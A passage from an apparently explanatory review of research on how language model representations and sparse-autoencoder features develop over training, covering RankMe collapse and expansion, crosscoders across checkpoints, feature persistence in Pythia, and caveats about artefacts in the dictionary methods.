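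| α | Variances | RankMe |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 4.00 |
| 1 | 1, 0.50, 0.33, 0.25 | 3.46 |
| 2 | 1, 0.25, 0.11, 0.06 | 2.43 |

### Collapse, expansion and compression

Li and colleagues ran 15,000 passages of web text through checkpoints of Pythia models (160 million to 12 billion parameters) and OLMo-2 models (1 and 7 billion). For each passage, they recorded the last layer's representation of the last token. The training loss fell almost steadily, but RankMe fell, rose and fell again.

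The first drop was rapid and coincided with the warm-up, when the learning rate increases at the start of training. In Pythia the warm-up takes 1,430 steps, which is 1 percent of training or about 3 billion tokens. After 1,000 steps, OLMo-2-7B produced repetitive text largely unrelated to the context. RankMe then grew two- to threefold before declining again as variance became concentrated in the strongest directions. Li and colleagues plot this second turning point but don't give its step number. They found the same three phases in the intermediate layers. OLMo-2-7B may also have gone through a further expansion and compression late in training.

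The repetitive text suggests that the dimension was low early in training because the representations hardly distinguished one context from another, rather than because the model started with a smooth, simple shape. Yao and colleagues saw something similar in modular addition, where all the number embeddings pointed in nearly the same direction before they formed a ring.

The later rise and fall also resembles a pattern seen in modular addition. In the transformers that Tang and colleagues trained, the local dimension rose during memorization and fell as the network generalized.

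### Short word sequences first, trivia later

To find out what the models learned in each phase, Li and colleagues compared Pythia with a simple statistical model. To predict a token, this model finds the longest ending of the current text that also occurs in the training data and checks which tokens followed it there. For the trivia questions in TriviaQA, this matching ending was at most five tokens long in 89 percent of cases. A language model whose probabilities rank the answers in a similar order has therefore mostly memorized short word sequences.

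This agreement rose during the expansion, peaked near its end, and levelled off or declined slightly during the compression. Accuracy on SciQ, a set of multiple-choice science questions, improved in both phases. Accuracy on TriviaQA rose suddenly around when memorization levelled off, so most of the gain came during the compression.

Li and colleagues conclude that the models learned short-range statistics during the expansion and learned to use long contexts during the compression. The evidence for the second claim is thin because it depends on treating TriviaQA as a long-context task. Trivia questions are usually only a sentence or two long, and answering them requires knowing rare facts, so the late gain could come from learning those facts instead.

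It is also unclear whether the compression helps the model. Across checkpoints, the correlation between SciQ accuracy and RankMe ranged from −0.62 to −0.89, depending on the model. But accuracy also improved during the expansion, when RankMe was rising, so the negative relationship does not hold in every phase. Li and colleagues describe their findings as primarily correlational.

In an ablation, removing the ten strongest directions from Pythia-1B's representations left SciQ accuracy almost unchanged, at 0.85 compared with 0.84. Keeping only those ten reduced it to 0.23, about the accuracy of guessing among four answers. For this task, the model therefore does not need the directions in which variance accumulates.

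### Rare tokens in a narrow layer

Li and colleagues trace the phases to two properties of language models. Some tokens are far more common than others, and the last layer has far fewer dimensions than the vocabulary has tokens. They reproduce the phases in a small linear model that turns an input x into features θx and then into logits Wθx, one for each class, where the classes represent tokens.

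In this model the common classes separate first. As its predictions for them become more confident, the features spread out and RankMe rises. The rare classes start to separate later, when no unused dimension is left. The model places them along directions it already uses, the strongest direction grows fastest, and RankMe falls.

Three controls support this explanation. The compression disappeared when all classes were equally common, when the model had enough dimensions, and when squared error replaced cross-entropy. In the second control, three dimensions were enough for four classes, which makes sense because adding the same amount to all four logits does not change the probabilities.

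The accompanying proof explains less than the simulation. It shows that the strength σᵢ of each direction changes at a rate proportional to its current value:

dσᵢ/dt = gᵢσᵢ

This resembles the early growth of modes in the linear networks of Saxe and colleagues. But if gᵢ were the same for all directions, their shares of the variance, and therefore RankMe, would not change. Compression requires the strongest direction to have the largest gᵢ. This happens in the simulation, but the proof does not establish that it must happen.

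The model also has no context. Its inputs are all perpendicular to one another, so training on one input does not change the output for another. The model can explain why the dimension rises and falls, but not why a language model would get better at using distant words.

### Changes after pretraining

Developers usually train a language model further after pretraining to make it follow instructions. Li and colleagues measured RankMe through three stages of this post-training in Tülu 3.1, which starts from Llama-3.1-8B:

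- In supervised fine-tuning, where the model learns to imitate example answers, RankMe rose.
- In direct preference optimization, where it learns from pairs of better and worse answers, RankMe rose further.
- In reinforcement learning with rewards for answers that a program can check, RankMe fell.

After 2,400 steps of reinforcement learning, the model did better than its pre-reinforcement-learning version on a set of competition mathematics problems when each had 16 attempts per problem, but worse when each had 256. Li and colleagues associate the lower RankMe with less varied answers. But reinforcement learning changes much else in a model, so this comparison can't show that the loss of dimensions reduced the variety.

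### Why a curve can stay the same while the dimension falls

RankMe cannot show that smooth shapes become sparse during the compression phase, because it describes the variance of all representations together, and any particular curve contributes only a little to it.

Suppose the representations vary equally along ten directions, two of which contain the ring of months. RankMe is then 10. If the variance along one of the other eight directions grows tenfold, RankMe drops to 5.7, even though the ring is unchanged.

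Measuring RankMe on the months alone would help, but the result would still depend on the kind of sparsity. The ring in the earlier co-occurrence example has three harmonics with strengths in the ratio 1 to 0.27 to 0.12, which gives a RankMe of 4.3. If the second and third harmonics disappeared, the months would become sparser in the Fourier sense and RankMe would fall to 2. If each month instead moved to its own perpendicular direction, the months would become as sparse as possible in the dictionary sense, but RankMe would rise to 11. For a ring like this one, a falling dimension would therefore be evidence against dictionary sparsity, so it can't be treated as a general sign of it.

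### One dictionary for several checkpoints

Dictionary methods follow features individually. The difficulty is that feature 500 in one sparse autoencoder has nothing to do with feature 500 in another. A crosscoder avoids this by fitting a single dictionary to several checkpoints at once. Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, used one of the form

f = ReLU(Σ E_c x_c + b) and x̂_c = D_c f + b_c

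Here x_c is the representation of a token at checkpoint c, and the sum runs over the checkpoints. All checkpoints share the same list of coefficients f, but each has its own encoder E_c and decoder D_c. Column i of D_c is the direction of feature i at that checkpoint, and the column's length indicates how strongly the feature is present. Training minimizes

Σ ‖x_c − x̂_c‖² + Σ fᵢ‖D_c,i‖

where the first sum runs over checkpoints and the second over checkpoints and features.

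For example, suppose a feature's vector is (0.1, 0) at the first checkpoint, (0.6, 0.8) at the second and (0, 1) at the third. Its length goes from 0.1 to 1 and stays there, so the feature appeared between the first and second checkpoints. Between the second and third it turned by 37 degrees.

Bayazit and colleagues wanted to know how models learn to make verbs agree with their subjects. In Pythia-1B, accuracy on such sentences rose from near chance to over 90 percent between 128 million and 4 billion tokens. They fitted crosscoders with 16,384 features to the middle layer and estimated how much the model's preference for the correct verb depended on each feature at each checkpoint. The table shows how this importance was divided among three checkpoints for four of the features:

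| Feature responds to | 1 billion tokens | 4 billion | 286 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| The word piece "ans", as in "vans" | 0.53 | 0.33 | 0.15 |
| The noun "woman" | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.34 |
| Plural nouns for people | 0.02 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
| Prepositions | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

Bayazit and colleagues see a gradual move from features for specific tokens to more abstract ones. The examples fit this, but the shares measure a feature's importance for one task, not whether it exists. The "woman" feature may well have been present throughout, even though its share fell to 0.10 before recovering. In OLMo-1B, accuracy mostly levelled off after 33 billion tokens, but the middle layer's representations kept changing up to 3 trillion, so much of the reorganization had no visible effect on this task.

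### Tokens before concepts

In *Tracking the Feature Dynamics in LLM Training*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained an ordinary sparse autoencoder for each checkpoint. They started each one from the finished weights of the one before, so that a feature would tend to keep the same number from one checkpoint to the next. Their main results come from the fourth layer of Pythia-410M.

They distinguish token-level features, which respond mostly to a single token such as "century", from concept-level features. One concept-level feature, for user authentication, responds to both "authentication" and "getRole()". Token-level features were present from the first checkpoint, before any training. An untrained network already gives each token its own random embedding, so different occurrences of "century" presumably still have similar representations a few layers later.

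To measure how concept-level features formed, Xu and colleagues took the text positions, typically 25, that activated a feature most strongly at the end of training. At every checkpoint, they computed the average cosine similarity between the representations of these positions and subtracted the average for random positions. For most concept-level features, this difference started low, rose gradually and levelled off. Number structure also grew gradually in Fu and colleagues' pretraining runs.

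This measure, like restricted loss in the modulo-113 network, is defined using the finished solution, so it would miss a concept that the model represented early in training and later lost.

### How far the directions turn

Xu and colleagues compared each feature's direction during training with its final direction. The similarity was low early on, then rose rapidly and plateaued late in training. Many features already responded to the same things as at the end of training while their directions were still changing.

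Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues (2026), in *Features have life history. And we should care*, found an even larger gap between meaning and direction. They trained separate autoencoders on seven checkpoints of Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M and matched features whose activations on 20,000 tokens had a correlation of at least 0.5. The most persistent features already responded to much the same tokens at step 1,000 as at the end of training. But their directions at step 1,000 were hardly closer to their final directions than random ones, which in a space with hundreds of dimensions means they turned by nearly 90 degrees.

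When Stecher and colleagues put the step-1,000 directions of these features back into the fully trained Pythia-160M, the loss rose by 0.96. Removing the features altogether raised it by about as much, so the early directions were useless to the later model.

Directions found early in training can stop working later even if the features have not moved relative to each other. If the whole space of representations rotated during training, every direction would turn, but all the distances between representations would stay the same, and months arranged in a ring would still form a ring. Comparing each direction only with its own final position cannot distinguish such a shared rotation from a rearrangement of the features.

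### Which features survive

Stecher and colleagues report that features appeared, disappeared and reorganized about 40 times faster per step in the first 1 percent of training than afterwards. The rate at which new features appeared fell by another factor of about ten over the rest of the run.

Features with more varied activations were much more likely to survive. In Pythia-160M, 43 percent of the quarter of features with the most varied activations at step 1,000 survived to the end, compared with 0.6 percent of the least varied quarter. In Pythia-410M, the figures were 38 and 0.4 percent.

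About 50 features in each model were stable at four or more of the six checkpoints after the start of training. In Pythia-160M, 37 of the 51 persistent features were present by step 1,000, when the model still predicted text poorly. Stecher and colleagues could partly predict at that point which features would persist. Given one feature that would persist and one that would not, their classifier ranked the persistent one higher about four times out of five. Identifying individual persistent features was much harder, and only 4 of the classifier's top 37 candidates persisted.

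Stecher and colleagues arranged the features in a hierarchy in which a broad feature is active on most of the tokens that activate the narrower features below it. To test whether persistent features matter more, they removed whole groups of features, similar in size, from all the layers they studied and measured the increase in loss.

| Features removed | Pythia-160M | Pythia-410M |
|---|---|---|
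| Persistent features | 0.90 | 0.52 |
| Less persistent features at the same level of the hierarchy | 0.57 | 0.14 |
| Features at the bottom of the hierarchy | −0.01 | 0.24 |

The persistent features mattered most in both models, although in Pythia-160M the error ranges for the first two rows overlap. The most important ones in Pythia-160M mostly respond to damaged characters, fragments of Chinese, Japanese or Korean characters and similar debris, rather than to concepts in the ordinary sense. Removing these 19 features raised the loss by 0.91, with a wide margin of error. Removing the other 32, which respond to things like word endings and sentence openings, raised it by only 0.001.

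### The weights that produce the output

All these studies look at representations inside the model. In *Learning to Read Out*, He, Shen and colleagues (2026) instead applied a crosscoder to the unembedding matrix, which contains one vector for each vocabulary token. A token's logit is the inner product of its vector with the model's last representation. Because the matrix is part of the weights, they could cover the whole vocabulary at 32 checkpoints without running any text through the model.

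In the crosscoder Bayazit and colleagues used, a feature has the same coefficient at every checkpoint, so for a given token it is active at all of them or none. The crosscoder of He and colleagues adds a gate that switches the feature off at any checkpoint where its coefficient times the length of its direction is below a threshold. They took the gate from *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* by Ge, Shu and colleagues, who had fitted a crosscoder to representations from 800 million tokens of text.

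In the three Pythia models that He and colleagues studied, the features changed most between steps 512 and 1,600. Word categories such as nouns for animals also became readable from the matrix around this time. In Pythia-160M, linear probes could identify all 35 categories by step 1,000. In OLMo-2-7B, the largest change came between steps 9,000 and 28,000, or 1 to 3 percent of the way through main pretraining, but it was not clearly distinguishable from chance.

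The studies of Pythia thus agree that a great deal happens in the first 1 or 2 percent of training:

| Event in Pythia | Approximate steps |
|---|---|
| Overall dimension collapses | During the warm-up, which ends at 1,430 |
| Features appear and disappear fastest | 0 to 1,000 |
| Verb agreement improves from near chance to over 90 percent | 64 to 2,000 |
| Unembedding features reorganize | 512 to 1,600 |

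Features therefore formed fastest at about the time the overall dimension was collapsing. A model can evidently develop many new features while most of its variance lies in a few directions.

The warm-up ends in the same period, but it may not be the cause. He and colleagues trained small models with 31 million parameters and found that halving the warm-up did not change when the unembedding features typically peaked. When they changed only the learning rate of the unembedding matrix, the typical feature peaked at step 128 with a quarter of the normal rate, at step 64 with the normal rate and at step 32 with four times the normal rate.

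He and colleagues also found that the unembedding matrix can lag behind the representations. By step 512, a probe could identify almost perfectly from Pythia-6.9B's last representation whether the subject of a simple sentence was singular or plural, but the model still chose between two verb forms no better than chance. The rise in accuracy that Bayazit and colleagues used to select checkpoints may therefore partly show when Pythia learned to express what it already represented.

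### Births and deaths that may be artefacts

The main objection to these histories is that dictionaries trained with different random seeds learn partly different features, as He and colleagues point out, citing Paulo and Belrose. If a feature has no match at the next checkpoint, the cause may therefore be the new dictionary rather than a change in the model, especially if the feature was one of several that together covered a curve.

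The objection applies most directly to Stecher and colleagues, who trained all their autoencoders independently. Their checkpoints are also unevenly spaced, with a first interval of 1,000 steps, a second of 9,000 and later ones of 23,000 to 40,000. If random differences between autoencoders produced the same number of false births in every interval, births per step would fall ninefold from the first interval to the second, and up to about fourfold more after that, even in a model that never changed. The reported declines are larger, about fortyfold and tenfold, so they are probably partly real, but the size of the real decline is uncertain.

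The evidence for the persistent features is stronger. A random difference between two autoencoders can easily break a match, but it is unlikely to create a whole series of matches across separately trained autoencoders. The count of persistent features is therefore more likely to be too low than too high.

Training two autoencoders with different seeds on the same checkpoint would show how many features fail to match even when the model is identical. If 30 percent fail, then a 30 percent mismatch between two checkpoints is not evidence that the model changed.

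Xu and colleagues reduced the problem by initializing each autoencoder from the previous one. This creates the opposite risk, that an autoencoder may retain an inherited feature that a fresh one would not find. They report a control experiment in which this procedure alone did not explain the convergence of features.

A shared dictionary removes the need to match features across checkpoints, since each feature has one number and one list of coefficients for all of them. The features are still not unique, because another seed could produce a different shared dictionary. To check how much this matters, He et al. fitted 21 dictionaries with varying settings to the Pythia models. The main reorganization fell between steps 512 and 1,600 in 20 of them and in the adjacent window in the other. When they measured directly how far the matrix moved, without any dictionary, the largest change came slightly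 earlier. The early timing therefore does not depend on a particular set of features.

The evidence for how individual features develop is less reliable. In the main dictionary for Pythia-1B, 24 percent of the features peaked early and then faded, but only 0.02 percent did when He and colleagues left out the checkpoints before step 256. These features may really have come and gone within the first few hundred steps, or they may describe little more than the random starting weights, which training soon overwrites.

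The penalty for active features can create false births even in a shared dictionary. Suppose a feature contributes 0.4 to a representation at one checkpoint and 2 at the next. Under the loss that Bayazit and colleagues used, the crosscoder minimizes its loss by assigning the feature contributions of 0 and 1.5, because each unit of contribution adds 1 to the penalty. A weak feature that grew stronger would thus appear to be new at the second checkpoint. The penalty that He and colleagues used levels off for large contributions, so it distorts strong features less.

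Sharing the coefficients also builds in the assumption that the relative strength of a feature's responses to different tokens stays the same across checkpoints, except where the gate switches the feature off. Only the feature's direction and length can vary. If a model widened a feature for "woman" into one for all nouns that refer to people, a shared dictionary would probably represent this continuous change as one feature fading while another grew.
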